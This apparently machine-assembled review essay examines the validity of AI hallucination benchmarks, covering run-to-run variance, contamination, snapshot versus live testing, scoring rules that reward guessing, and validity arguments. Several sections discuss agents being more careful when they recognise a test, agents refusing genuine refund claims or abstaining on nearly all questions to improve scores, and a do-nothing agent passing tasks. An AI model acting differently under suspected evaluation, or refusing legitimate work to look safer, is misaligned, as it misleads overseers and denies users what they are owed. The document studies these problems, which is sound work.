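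*CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates how much chat scores on a ten-point scale vary between prompts, judges and repeated answers. For a Qwen model, the variance was 1.53 between prompts, 0.95 between judges and 0.27 between repeated answers. For Claude and Gemini models, the estimated variance between repeated answers was zero. Agents probably vary more from run to run, because one different click can lead to a different page and then to different decisions. Zhang and colleagues saw outcomes diverge drastically from identical starting points, which is partly why they froze their test cases.

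Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, describes a 570-item test of office tasks that was run eight times for most models. Eight runs give a good estimate of a model's average score, but not of how much the score varies between runs. By Roig's formula, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from R runs is about 1/√(2(R − 1)), or 27% for eight runs. If two models' standard deviations are 2.0 and 2.5 points, the difference could easily be due to chance.

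With a fixed number of runs, a developer who cares only about the average rate learns more from new items than from repeats, because new items average out both the peculiarities of individual items and random variation. Repeats are useful when the developer needs to know whether the agent is more like A or B.

### Items the model has seen and tests it recognises

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the benchmark. Roig's review cites a check by Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, regularly solved easy programming problems published on one website before 5 September 2021, but solved none of the later ones they tried. Roig also cites a 2024 analysis in which only 9 of 30 prominent models came with information about overlap between their training data and the tests.

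Contamination of a hallucination benchmark would usually make an agent look more truthful than it is. A model trained on the items can learn that a certain form has no "Company eye" field without learning to check forms. Roig addresses this by filling in the names, numbers and files at random for each run, so that no model sees the same test twice. This prevents a model from memorising answers, but not from learning the pattern. After enough tasks about missing fields, a model may learn to question odd field names but still accept everything else without checking.

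Developers can estimate the effect of exposure to a benchmark by writing new items in the same way as the old ones and testing models trained before and after its release on both sets. Suppose an earlier model hallucinates on 30% of the old items and 31% of the new ones, and a later model on 15% and 27%. The hallucination rate fell by 15 points on the old items but only 4 on the new ones, so about 11 points of the improvement on the old items are probably due to exposure and about 4 are real.

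A model can also recognise a test it has never seen, from clues such as invented company names or a customer who writes like a language model. If it is more careful when it suspects a test, its benchmark score will understate how often it hallucinates in real use. Suppose an agent hallucinates in 5% of cases when it suspects a test and 15% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 70% of the benchmark's cases and 10% of real ones, its hallucination rate will be 8% on the benchmark and 14% in real use. Agents that differ only in how readily they spot a test would also get different scores.

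Asking the agent whether it thinks it is being tested is a poor check, because the question may make it suspicious. A better check is to change the cues and keep the problem the same. A developer could replace the telltale names and phrases in a set of snapshots with ones from real company records, then insert the telltale ones into copies of real cases. If the hallucination rate moves one way when the cues are removed and the other way when they are added, recognition of the test is affecting the score. Because the real records are confidential, a company would probably have to run this experiment on its own data.

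### Snapshots and live runs

The snapshots in MIRAGE-Bench freeze everything the agent would see, so each tested model faces the same decision, and the judge sees the same evidence as the model. Other researchers can rerun the test without setting up six environments, some of which need their own servers or virtual machines. In a live run, an agent may avoid an error with the missing button only because its route never reaches that page. Snapshots also make rare situations easier to study, since a developer needs to reach each one only once.

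What they lose is the aftermath. Let a be the chance that an agent with a correct picture of its situation forms a false belief at the next step, and let c be the chance that an agent with a false belief corrects it at the next step. Over a long run, the share of steps at which the agent has a false belief approaches

a / (a + c)

If a is 2%, the share is about 4% for an agent with c = 50% and about 29% for one with c = 5%. A snapshot test that starts from correct histories measures only a, so it would give both agents the same score. MIRAGE-Bench also partly measures c, because some of its items have flawed histories in which the agent has to notice that an earlier step failed. But the errors in those histories are mostly another model's, and an agent might correct them more or less readily than its own.

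HalluWorld comes closest to a direct comparison of live and static testing. Liu and colleagues asked 12 models the same questions along the same routes in two conditions. In the live condition, each question came partway through a conversation containing the moves and observations so far. In the static condition, the models saw the same states without the navigation. Five models hallucinated significantly less in the live condition, and none hallucinated significantly more. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 40.7% in the static condition and 27.4% in the live one. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing the results of actions helps a model keep an accurate picture of the world. If the live conversation also contained information that the static version left out, that alone could explain the difference.

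We calculated from their figures that the rank correlation between the static and live rates across the 12 models is only 0.20, with a rough 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.69. Overall rates on HalluWorld's main test, which is also static, have a higher rank correlation with the live rates, at 0.70 (0.21 to 0.91). But the main test predicts the size of the live rates poorly. GPT-5.5's rate, for example, was 5.0% on the main test and more than five times that in the live condition. The correlation of 0.20 is low partly because most of the models had similar live rates, between 36% and 40% for ten of the 12.

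Liu and colleagues also report that hallucination rates rise along a route, by a median of 5.1 points per fifth of the route in the static condition and 6.6 in the live one. There are two reasons to doubt that this rise reflects compounding error. First, one model made all the moves, so the other models' mistakes could not affect the route. Second, the rise is nearly confined to the multi-room levels. On other levels, live rates were flat or falling, and an average over all level types, weighted by the number of questions, gives a rise of less than one point per fifth. Most of the overall rise may therefore come from harder questions appearing later.

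### A study that would settle the question

To find out whether snapshot scores carry over, researchers would have to compare them with the same agents' behaviour in live runs. A suitable study might go like this:

1. Choose 20 agents with different models and scaffolds, and run each of them five times on 200 tasks in environments that can be reset. That makes 20,000 live runs.
2. Have people who don't know which agent produced a run label a random sample of steps, with extra steps from risky moments. Record whether the agent hallucinated, whether it later corrected the error and whether any harm followed.
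3. Freeze a random selection of steps from every agent's runs. Give each agent its own frozen steps and those of the other agents, and ask for the next action several times.
4. From some of the frozen steps, let the agent continue for ten more.

If an agent hallucinates at a different rate on its own frozen steps than at the same steps in the live runs, freezing has changed something, perhaps by leaving out information that the scaffold kept outside the prompt. If it hallucinates less on other agents' steps than on its own, a shared set of snapshots underestimates its hallucination rate. The continued runs would show how much agents differ in how well they recover from errors.

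The main result would be how well the snapshot rates predict the live rates on tasks not used to build the snapshots. Researchers should report the error in the predicted rates as well as the correlation, since HalluWorld's results show that a test can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. With 20 agents, an observed correlation of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.92, which would be enough to show that the test has some predictive value but not that it predicts very well.

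The study would need fewer agent runs than were in the leaderboard data Hardy and colleagues analysed, though the labelling would add a lot to the cost. If the snapshots did well, developers could then use them with more confidence and reserve live runs for checking recovery.

### Do benchmark scores predict hallucination at work?

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compare their hallucination rates with incidents or logs from deployed agents, so their results don't show whether the rates predict hallucination in real use.

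The studies of task success come somewhat closer. Hardy and colleagues combined results from the nine benchmarks into an estimate for each model, adjusted for tasks and scaffolds, and compared it with scores on four other benchmarks. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.79, against 0.46 for a simple average of the nine scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons involve only six or seven models, and two of the four benchmarks are closely related to benchmarks in the original nine. Hardy and colleagues say that this is not evidence of validity in deployment. Roig reports that traditional benchmark rankings predict performance on office tasks poorly, but those tasks are also simulated, and Roig works for the company that built the test. The experiment with real customers that Caban describes is closer to actual use, and it found that the simulated scores were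 wrong in a consistent direction.

Incident reports leave out hallucinations that nobody noticed, so matching benchmark scores to them is not enough to show that the scores predict hallucination in real use. An agent whose users check everything will have more reports than one whose users check nothing, even if both hallucinate equally often. A company would need to audit a random sample of ordinary runs for hallucinations and count how many runs gave the agent an opportunity to hallucinate.

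Companies also tend to deploy only agents with good scores, which makes any test look less predictive than it is. If scores and real hallucination rates correlate at r among all agents, and the standard deviation of scores among the deployed ones is a fraction u of the original, then the correlation among the deployed agents is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose benchmark scores correlate with results in real use at r = 0.60 across all agents, and the standard deviation of scores among deployed agents is u = 0.40 times that among all agents. The correlation among deployed agents is then 0.29. An analyst who looked only at deployed agents might conclude that a useful benchmark was nearly worthless.

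The refund company could avoid both the selection and the danger by testing agents in the background. Several agents with very different scores would receive copies of the same real cases and propose actions, while a person handled each case as usual. Auditors could compare the proposals with the records. This would still miss some compounding errors because the agents' proposals wouldn't be carried out, but no agent's mistake could send money to the wrong person.

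If the scores predict poorly, benchmarks could instead report a measure of capability, which Burden distinguishes from performance. An average success rate on mazes holds only for that mixture of mazes, whereas the largest maze a system can reliably solve also helps predict how it will do on new ones. For an agent, the equivalent might be a curve showing how the hallucination rate rises with the number of steps since it last saw the relevant fact. A company whose cases are longer than the benchmark's could then read off the rate for its own cases. This would work only if distance from the fact causes the errors, rather than something else about long cases. Developers could check this by padding short cases with irrelevant steps.

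## What happens when the scores are used?

Suppose the refund company replaces its agent with one whose hallucination score is 4% instead of 12%. Over the next month, fewer refunds go to strangers, but the new agent turns away three times as many customers with genuine claims. The benchmark included only cases with missing orders, so an agent could improve its score by refusing more often. Messick would call the wrongly denied refunds consequential evidence. Theorists disagree about whether such evidence bears on the benchmark's validity or only on the decision to switch agents.

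### Are bad consequences evidence against a test?

Messick would count the lost refunds against the benchmark because they result from its omission of claims that the agent ought to pay. A good practical argument for his view is that nobody can list in advance everything a test leaves out, and harm in use is often the first sign of a gap. If benchmark developers treat harm as somebody else's concern, they have little reason to look for it, and the gap remains.

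The educational researcher James Popham argued in the 1990s that consequences matter a great deal but aren't part of validity, and Borsboom takes a similar view. In their favour, the gap existed before anybody bought an agent, and someone who read the items could have seen that none was solvable even if no customer had ever been turned away. An accurate score can also do harm, for instance if a company uses it to justify dismissing staff it still needs. On this view, consequences are at most a clue to a flaw. Counting them as part of validity also makes the concept too broad, as Freiesleben complains. If "valid" covers both accuracy and good effects, two people can agree on every fact about a benchmark and still disagree about whether it is valid, because they want different things from it.

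Messick and his critics would both investigate the lost refunds and add solvable cases to the test, but they disagree about whose job this is. Messick considers a validation report incomplete until somebody has followed up on how people use the scores, while the critics would leave that to the company or a regulator. Popham and Borsboom seem right that the accuracy of scores and the effects of using them should be judged separately, but Messick's approach makes it more likely that somebody will examine those effects. Since benchmark developers rarely have access to customers' records, the company would have to collect the evidence and the developers would have to respond to it.

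If developers train agents to do well on a benchmark, scores may improve without any change in the agents' tendency to hallucinate. Even on Borsboom's own account, the test would then be losing its validity, because differences in scores would no longer come from differences in that tendency.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

A test's scoring rule also affects what developers train models to do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and it will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The second stage could teach the model to say "I don't know", but they argue that it often fails to because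 developers optimise models for tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention.

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model with probability p of being right earns p on average by guessing, so guessing is better than abstaining however small p is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

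Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 right. The second model scores 70 points to the first model's 60, although it has stated 30 falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model that it should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

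p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% it would expect to lose 0.6 points and should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which must be a slip, since answering would then pay above 67%.) The cautious model in the example still gets 60 points, and the guesser drops to 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

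Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions must state the threshold, because the right level of caution depends on it and no single model will do best at every threshold. They also want the penalties in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, since a few extra hallucination tests won't outweigh many tests that reward guessing.

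The mathematics in Kalai and colleagues' paper shows what a model that maximises its score would do, but not how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from the way benchmarks are marked. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another incentive, which new marking rules would not remove. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training on their preferences passes this on to the model. Sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" also ignores how serious an error is, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and this omission matters a lot for agents.

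### Penalties for actions

Suppose a correct refund saves the company £5 of staff time, a refund to a stranger costs it £45, and passing the case to a colleague counts as zero. If the agent is right with probability p, paying the refund gains the company 5p − 45(1 − p) pounds on average, which is positive when p is above 0.9. This is the same rule as before with t = 0.9, because an error costs nine times what a correct refund saves.

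Now suppose the bank can reverse 80% of mistaken payments and each attempt costs £2. The expected cost of an error falls to 0.2 × £45 + £2 = £11, and the threshold for paying falls to 11/(5 + 11), or 69%.

The agent can also ask the customer to confirm the order number. If the question costs £1 in time and patience, and the agent is right 99% of the time once it has the answer, the options have these expected values:

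| Option | Agent is 80% sure | Agent is 95% sure | Agent is 98% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now, with no way to reverse it | −£5.00 | £2.50 | £4.00 |
| Ask first, with no way to reverse it | £3.50 | £3.50 | £3.50 |
| Pay now, when reversal is possible | £1.80 | £4.20 | £4.68 |
| Ask first, when reversal is possible | £3.84 | £3.84 | £3.84 |
| Pass the case to a colleague | £0 | £0 | £0 |

An agent that is 95% sure a payment is correct should ask first if the payment is final, and pay without asking if the bank can usually reverse it. A benchmark that treats a question as an abstention would give the agent no points for asking. With the penalty for t = 0.9, paying would earn 0.5 points on average (0.95 − 0.05 × 9), so paying would score higher than asking even when the payment is final.

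Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A company can estimate these penalties for its own test, but it has to decide whose losses count. The £45 is the company's loss, but a customer who waits two weeks for rent money may lose more, and including her loss would change the value of every option.

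### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, developed the proposal further. In their case study, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But according to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, all four scored worse at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than if they had abstained on every question.

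Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. When the prompt included the penalty rule for a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points, so the wording of the instructions affected abstention far more than the penalty did.

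The models may not know how likely they are to be right, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. Some models partly substituted their own estimate for the stated one, so the test doesn't fully isolate their use of the threshold. Moon also tested eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by at most 4.8 points. Two of them appeared to apply the threshold when told the probability, but hardly changed how often they abstained on the questions themselves. Moon didn't test the leading models or agents, so the results may not hold for them.

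Training can make models more responsive to the penalty for wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) identifies a reason why earlier attempts failed. A common training method generates several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the answers are right and half wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, so the size of the penalty has no effect. The paper's method removes the division. It also scales down all the rewards at high confidence thresholds to keep training stable, which doesn't change how confident a model must be for answering to be better than abstaining.

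The 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions with a threshold of 0.1 and 49% with a threshold of 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still below the 90% required in the instructions. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the model would lose an average of 0.9 points per answer (0.81 − 0.19 × 9), so it would score higher by never answering.

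Adding a penalty for hallucination to a benchmark also doesn't guarantee that truthful models rank highest. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a set of 15 questions for coding assistants, deducts more for invented information than for omissions. OpenAI's o3 was still among the best performers, although 10 of its 15 answers contained hallucinations. Four models hallucinated least, in six or seven answers each, but only one of them, Grok 4, did well overall. The other three lost most of their points for omissions. With 15 questions, the difference between seven hallucinated answers and ten could easily be chance. The ranking also depends on how many omissions the benchmark's developers consider as bad as one invention, which is a judgement about what programmers need.

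### What happens when developers train against a benchmark?

Once a hallucination benchmark becomes influential, developers have reason to train agents on tasks that resemble it. They already use benchmark material in training. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) notes that OpenAI included data from two maths benchmarks when it trained GPT-4. An agent trained on tasks that resemble a hallucination benchmark may refuse tasks it could have done, and it may improve only on hallucination triggers similar to those in the benchmark.

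Training a model to avoid hallucinations can also make it less useful. When Yin and colleagues further trained their over-eager tool user, it hallucinated less but also succeeded less often on solvable tasks. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, to answer or abstain according to confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, which wasn't in the training data, the model answered about 1% of questions. It declined about 94% of those that the original model had answered correctly and with enough estimated confidence to justify answering. Moon also cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning led a model to abstain on every question.

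Moon's model also shows how narrow such training can be. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions the model answered at the 0.75 threshold jumped from 1% to over 93%. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer less as the threshold rose, as it should, but the same instruction still removed its caution. The failure isn't inevitable. After similar training, Qwen2.5-7B did better at the untrained threshold than it would have by always abstaining, though Moon ran this only once. Some training methods now address excessive caution directly, such as *CalibraRL* (2026), which aims to discourage both unnecessary abstention and wrong answers in models that answer questions from supplied documents.

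These experiments deliberately trained models to abstain. Agent developers will plausibly overfit to a benchmark such as MIRAGE-Bench, but this is a prediction. Suppose the benchmark's triggers cause 30% of an agent's hallucinations in real use, and training removes four-fifths of those. The hallucination rate on the benchmark might fall from 40% to 8%, while hallucinations in real use fall by only 24%. Benchmark developers could detect this overfitting by keeping entire types of trigger secret, since new examples of a familiar type probably wouldn't reveal it.

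### Release decisions and contracts

A developer can overfit to a benchmark by using it to choose which version of an agent to release, even without training on it. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each with a 12% chance of hallucinating on any given item, and releases the one with the lowest score on 200 items. That score will average about 8% by chance alone. The developer should test the chosen version again on items not used in the choice, and publish that result.

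Caban proposes that when scores are used to decide deployment or compliance, the agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) should be at least 0.80, compared with 0.67 for exploratory work. This would rule out many current practices, since 26 of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed report no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. The threshold may be too high for rare hallucinations, where careful annotators can agree on nearly every run and still get a low alpha. Meeting it is also not enough, because raters can agree perfectly about a badly designed task. In one study that Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks.

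Public documents show which scores developers report, but not how much those scores influenced a release. Prandi and colleagues reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. All five reported results on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Only OpenAI and Microsoft reported results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit falsehoods.

If the refund company's contract only requires a hallucination rate below 10%, the vendor may find it easiest to make the agent refuse more often. The contract should also limit false refusals, name the scaffold being bought, and state what each kind of error costs. The company should keep some of its own past cases for the final test so the vendor can't train on them.

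### What the EU mapping study counted

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose systemic risks. An accompanying Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities, including "tendency to hallucinate", for developers to evaluate. Earlier, *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) had grouped benchmarks under technical requirements drawn from the Act, but it couldn't assess the suitability of the models' training data because its developers had no access to it.

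Prandi and colleagues measured how much of the Code's list existing benchmarks cover. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash tag each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests. Experts also tagged a sample of 597 questions, and the model's propensity tags agreed well with theirs (a kappa of 0.82). They report that, on average, 61.6% of a benchmark's "regulatory-relevant questions" concern hallucination.

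We can reproduce this figure from their counts:

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Tagged as hallucination | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 115,700 | 88,648 | 76.6% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 4,018 | 6.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 | 9,094 | 83.0% |
| Big Bench Hard | Varied hard tasks | 6,511 | 2,330 | 35.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 2,500 | 1,852 | 74.1% |
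| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 790 | 738 | 93.4% |

The six hallucination shares average 61.6%. Each is a share of all the questions in a benchmark, not only the relevant ones, and the average gives TruthfulQA's 790 questions as much weight as MMLU's 115,700. Because a question can have several tags, the shares for other tags can add up to more than 38.4%.

MMLU supplies 83% of the questions tagged as hallucination. Its test set has only about 14,000 questions, and the total of 115,700 appears to include a much larger set of training questions distributed with it. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that MMLU tests hallucination only incidentally, because they count any wrong answer to a factual question as hallucination, which mixes ignorance with fabrication.

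This kind of coverage shows what the questions are about, but not that the answers are graded correctly, that a low error rate means low risk, or that the results apply to agents. Only 191 questions were tagged for tool use and five for autonomy, so these benchmarks barely test hallucinated actions.

The study's inference from topics to risks is even weaker. Prandi and colleagues treat hallucination as a component of "harmful manipulation" and conclude that benchmarks cover 88.2% of that risk. They got this figure by adding up tags, which counts some questions more than once. More importantly, a regulator can't learn whether a model manipulates people from its answer to an exam question about geography.

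Prandi and colleagues found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research in the six benchmarks they examined. They chose these mostly from benchmarks that large developers report, and left out tests of coding and mathematics. Caban repeats the finding as if it covered all public benchmarks. The study's main conclusion, that such benchmarks can't by themselves supply the evidence the Code requires, is well supported and would hold even if the judge model had mislabelled many questions.

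### What should a developer monitor after release?

Counting only hallucinations would miss the damage to the refund company. Customers the agent wrongly turns away may give up without complaining, so staff should re-examine a random sample of refusals. If 30 of 200 sampled refusals involved genuine claims, and the agent refused 1,000 customers that month, it wrongly turned away about 150 people.

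An average can also hide large differences between users. If the agent hallucinates in 2% of cases for nine-tenths of customers and 12% for the rest, the overall rate is 3%. A random audit of 500 cases would include only about 50 from the smaller group. If six of those contained hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval for that group's rate would be about 6% to 24%, so auditors should sample the group more heavily. In the customer-service experiment that Caban describes, speakers of Indian English were at a disadvantage, as were speakers of African American Vernacular English. Caban also reports that judge models are miscalibrated across dialects. A company that compares groups should therefore have people who know the dialects check a sample of each group's labels.

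The company should record the harm from each hallucinated action as well as the number of hallucinated actions. Suppose an update cuts hallucinated actions from 12 to 6 per 1,000 cases, but the average loss from each rises from £20 to £60 because the remaining errors involve larger payments. The total loss per 1,000 cases then rises from £240 to £360. A few very large losses can dominate the average, so the company should list them separately. It should also include harm to customers, which its own accounts may not show.

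If losses rise while the benchmark score improves, auditors should examine the cases behind the losses. If the losses came from large payments that the benchmark never included, that would be a reason to change the test. If the benchmark predicted the errors accurately but staff stopped checking the agent's payments because of its good score, the company would need to restore the checks.

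## How is the evidence put together into one argument?

By now the refund company might have expert ratings of its test items, error rates for its judge model, a generalisability study and an audit of refused customers. It still has to work out whether this evidence justifies the claim it wants to make, and which missing studies matter most. Kane designed his argument-based approach for this problem.

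### Kane's chain of inferences

The company first writes out its interpretive argument, the chain of inferences that leads from the test to its claim. In his later work, Kane described four inferences that recur in most uses of a test. For the refund agent, they look like this:

1. Scoring leads from what the agent did to a mark. It assumes that the marking rule fits the definition of hallucination and that the judge applies it accurately. A batch of false reports that the judge passed would refute it.
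2. Generalisation leads from the score on these 200 items to the average over all the items, judges and occasions that the company would accept as equivalent. A very different score on fresh items would refute it.
3. Extrapolation leads from that average to the agent's behaviour with real customers. Burden calls this the situational form of external validity. A low score followed by frequent hallucinations at work would refute it.
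4. Decision leads from the agent's behaviour to what the company should do. It assumes that the benefits of using the agent outweigh the harm. An audit showing that wrongly refused customers lose more than the company saves would refute it.

Each inference starts from the conclusion of the one before, so extra evidence for one can't make up for the failure of another. If the judge misses half of the false reports, testing 5,000 more items will make the estimated rate more precise but won't correct it.

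Looking for evidence against a validity claim matters because developers can easily choose studies their benchmark is bound to pass. For example, a high correlation with another benchmark that uses the same judge is weak evidence for the scoring inference. Before running a study, developers should therefore state which result would make them withdraw the claim.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

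Kane's chain shows where an argument could fail, but developers also need to know how much evidence a claim requires. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the gap between what a test measures and what someone wants to claim. If a system does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that is reasonable evidence that it can solve textbook linear algebra questions, because the skills overlap. It is much weaker evidence of expert human reasoning, which also includes common sense and adaptability.

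To judge the distance between a test and a claim, Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether the claim concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct. They also ask whether it concerns the same property as the test, and whether the reasoning passes through an intermediate construct. A developer might argue that an agent did well on snapshots, so it has a low tendency to hallucinate, so it will do well at work. That argument needs evidence about the tendency, but the developer can leave the tendency out by showing directly that snapshot scores predict results at work.

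Salaudeen and colleagues keep five forms of validity separate, whereas Messick treated his six aspects as parts of one judgement. For an agent that hallucinated on 12% of 200 web snapshots, their approach might give the following requirements. Each row also needs the evidence in the rows above it, except that a company can decide to deploy an agent without evidence for the claim about its general tendency.

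| Claim | What the claim concerns | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It would hallucinate on about 12% of similar snapshots | The criterion that the test measured | Content: the snapshots represent the defined set, and the marks are accurate |
| It seldom hallucinates in our staff's web tasks | A different criterion | Criterion and external: snapshot scores predict results in live tasks, including on unfamiliar sites |
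| It has a low tendency to hallucinate | A construct | Construct: different kinds of hallucination vary together, and separately from ability and caution |
| We should deploy it | A decision | Consequential: the effects of using it are acceptable |

An advantage of this approach is that a benchmark that fails to support one claim can still support a narrower one. If snapshot scores do not predict live behaviour, the developer can still report how agents respond to snapshots. The disadvantage is that nobody has a way to measure how far a claim goes beyond what was tested, so two reviewers may disagree about how much evidence is enough.

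Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) turned such judgements into a procedure in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control. For each property a study examined, three raters independently scored the study's construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A majority vote settled disagreements. Uuk and colleagues called the evidence speculative if any of the three validity scores was "insufficient", weak if most were "proceed with caution", and strong if most were "reasonable".

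The procedure is easy to inspect, but the last rule conflicts with Kane's chain. One study received the strong label because its construct and content validity were rated reasonable, even though its external validity (whether the result holds outside the laboratory) was rated only cautionary. Uuk and colleagues also worked out how a stricter and a more lenient rater might have scored the studies. The overall judgement changed for all eight properties under at least one of these alternatives, and for one property it changed direction. The raters may have agreed more than independent raters would, because they could see the same AI-written assessments. Anyone who scores hallucination benchmarks this way should publish the separate votes and repeat the analysis with other rules for combining them.

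### How often do developers argue for validity?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search found 2,189 papers, which a language model narrowed to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose the final set and answered a list of questions about each paper.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions are contested. The reviewers found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4%, but they applied this category generously, including papers that merely suggest their design captures users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the kind of evidence needed for extrapolation, and only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

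Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa. This kappa assumes that chance would spread answers evenly over the options. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 means that two reviewers gave the same answer for about 76% of papers. If their mistakes were independent and equally common in both directions, each reviewer would be wrong about 14% of the time. Correcting the percentages for this error rate, as we would correct a judge model's rates, hardly changes the 53.4% but lowers the 16.0% to about 3%.

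That correction is probably too large, because whether a paper contains a statistical test is easier to determine than most of the other questions. Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluation supports this. Caban and three language models independently coded every paper, and they agreed well on which agreement statistic a paper reports (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83) but much less on whether the statistic suits the study's design (0.54). So the finding that 26 papers report no agreement statistic is more reliable than the finding that 80% misuse or omit one. The four raters' estimates of the second figure ranged from 61% to 84%.

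Caban describes the 26 as papers with no statistic that corrects for chance, but another five report only percentage agreement, which doesn't correct for chance either, so the total is 31 of 55. Five of those 31 involved no ratings, so they had no agreement to report. Caban also chose some groups of papers because they were likely to have problems, so none of these figures can be used to estimate how common the problems are in the field.

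The language models used in the survey also hallucinated. Caban asked them to quote the sentence that supported each answer, and between 8% and 10% of the quotations don't appear in the paper the model was reading.

### Checklists

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a checklist. For each recommendation, the table adds an example for hallucination benchmarks and the part of Kane's argument that the recommendation mainly supports.

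| Recommendation | Example for a hallucination benchmark | Part of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Report invented facts and ignored observations separately | The claim |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Test whether agents can produce the required command format | Scoring |
| Use representative items | Sample situations from a blueprint | Generalisation |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say which tasks come from older benchmarks, and compare the results | Generalisation |
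| Prepare for contamination | Keep some items secret | Generalisation |
| Compare models statistically | Publish an interval for each difference | Generalisation |
| Analyse errors | Check whether failures come from misreading the page layout | Scoring |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why the chosen situations matter in real work | Extrapolation |

A developer could follow all eight recommendations without comparing scores with an agent's behaviour in use, since the last requires only a rationale, not a result. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item. They suggest that developers publish the completed checklist and explain any items they skipped.

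In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present a checklist for agent benchmarks that separates two requirements. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the ability the task is meant to test. It has outcome validity if its scores correctly show whether the agent succeeded. According to Caban, Zhu and colleagues found problems with task validity in seven of ten popular benchmarks, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

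The do-nothing agent's 38% pass rate on τ-bench's airline tasks is an example of poor task validity. When a customer asks for something that the airline's rules forbid, the correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent can pass by doing nothing, without knowing the rules. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, has a problem with outcome validity because it has too few tests to catch some wrong solutions. Better tests affected about 24% of the entries on its leaderboard.

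Zhu and colleagues report that such flaws can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cyberattack benchmark, reduced the overestimation of performance by a third. This is evidence that a checklist can make scores more accurate as well as improve documentation, although it comes from a single benchmark.

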